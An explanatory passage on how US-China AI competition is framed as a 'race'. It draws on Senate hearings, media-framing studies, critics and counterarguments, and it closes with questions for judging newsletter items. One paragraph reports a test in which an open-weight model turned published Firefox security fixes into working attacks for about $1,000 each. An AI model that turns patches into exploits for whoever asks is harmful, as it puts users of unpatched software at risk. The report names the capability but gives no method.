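The framing also affects rules at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that it has led American politicians to give up safeguards for speed. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked at the same hearing for regulation "that does not slow us down". All three speakers share the goal, but it is harder to prove that the framing caused the deregulation, since many Republicans opposed new rules anyway. The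 framing can also support regulation. The chip bills in the defence package would add rules, and their supporters talk about winning too.

### What research on race rhetoric has found

*Contending Frames*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), measured how often American news outlets described AI as a competition. CSET researchers first annotated 10,000 articles. They then wrote search queries for four ways of describing AI, including as an "economic gold rush", and ran them on English-language articles published from 2012 to 2020 by US national, newswire and trade outlets.

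In 2020 the competition frame appeared about as often as the other three combined. General outlets had converged on it, while specialist publications such as Foreign Affairs had become more varied. CSET warned that the convergence could undermine international work on standards and safety testing. The data end two years before ChatGPT, so the study can't show how common the framing is now. The search queries may also count articles that criticise the race idea along with those that promote it.

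*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined politicians and companies instead. It used thematic analysis, which sorts what speakers say into recurring ideas, to study the Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. One idea that senators and industry witnesses shared was "AI nationalism". Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, spoke of regulating in the "American way", and Altman connected American values with lightly regulated AI by talking about small businesses. Thematic analysis of hearings is good for showing how an argument works, but it is weaker evidence of how widely people hold that view, because senators choose whom to invite.

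Some critics think self-interest explains much of the race rhetoric. One, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, says the race story "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction", and that many of its promoters gain investment, looser rules or influence from it. That is a good reason to check their claims, but people can profit from a story that is true. Nathan Lambert's explanation in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) is less sinister. He says the claim that China will surely catch up spreads further than a more accurate account because it is simple.

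Describing the competition as a race could also start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel forced to start if the belief that there is a race becomes widespread. The paper concludes that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### The reply that the rivalry is real

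There is good evidence that Beijing treats AI as strategic. In October 2018 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Communist Party's Politburo that the country should take a leading position in core AI technologies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China plan to invest 1 trillion yuan and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

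AI companies did not invent the wider rivalry, either. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) used a language model to classify how more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025 described the other country. American uncertainty about China's intentions steadily gave way to the belief that China was a competitor or wanted to overturn the existing order. The study covers relations in general rather than AI, and what each side wrote may differ from what it did.

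The race also has military stakes. Parrack points out that computing power that runs AI for businesses can also run it for an army, and a country doesn't need the best model to do damage. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000. The model was months behind the best American ones, and anyone could download it.

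The United States and China are competing over AI, and critics who deny this are wrong. But the competition doesn't have to end with a winner. The two countries could compete over AI for decades, as they do over trade and naval power.

### Questions for a newsletter item

No independent source documents how China Watcher itself frames AI competition, so a reader has to judge each issue separately. Four questions help with any item about who is ahead:

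- Which measure does it use? Look for the test or quantity, the date, and whether the comparison is between countries, companies, open and closed models, or single sites.
- Whose estimate is it? Find the original and see how its authors reached the number and how uncertain they were.
- What does the source want? Research groups can prefer one answer as much as companies and politicians do, including groups that want AI to slow down.
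- Does anyone Chinese, or anyone who doubts the race, get to speak? Chinese voices can be less triumphant than Americans expect. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese technology leaders were playing down the idea that their country was about to overtake the United States.

Semafor's newsletter item *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) has a headline about AI models in general, but its finding concerns only cybersecurity. The photograph shows a Chinese company's stand at a Shanghai conference, which makes the item look like news about China, but the estimate compares open models with closed ones. The figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell chips or models but has a professional interest in security risks. For a second opinion, readers can compare it with a finding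 from CAISI, a US government body, that GLM-5.2, one of the models the UK institute had tested, was still "significantly less capable" at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.
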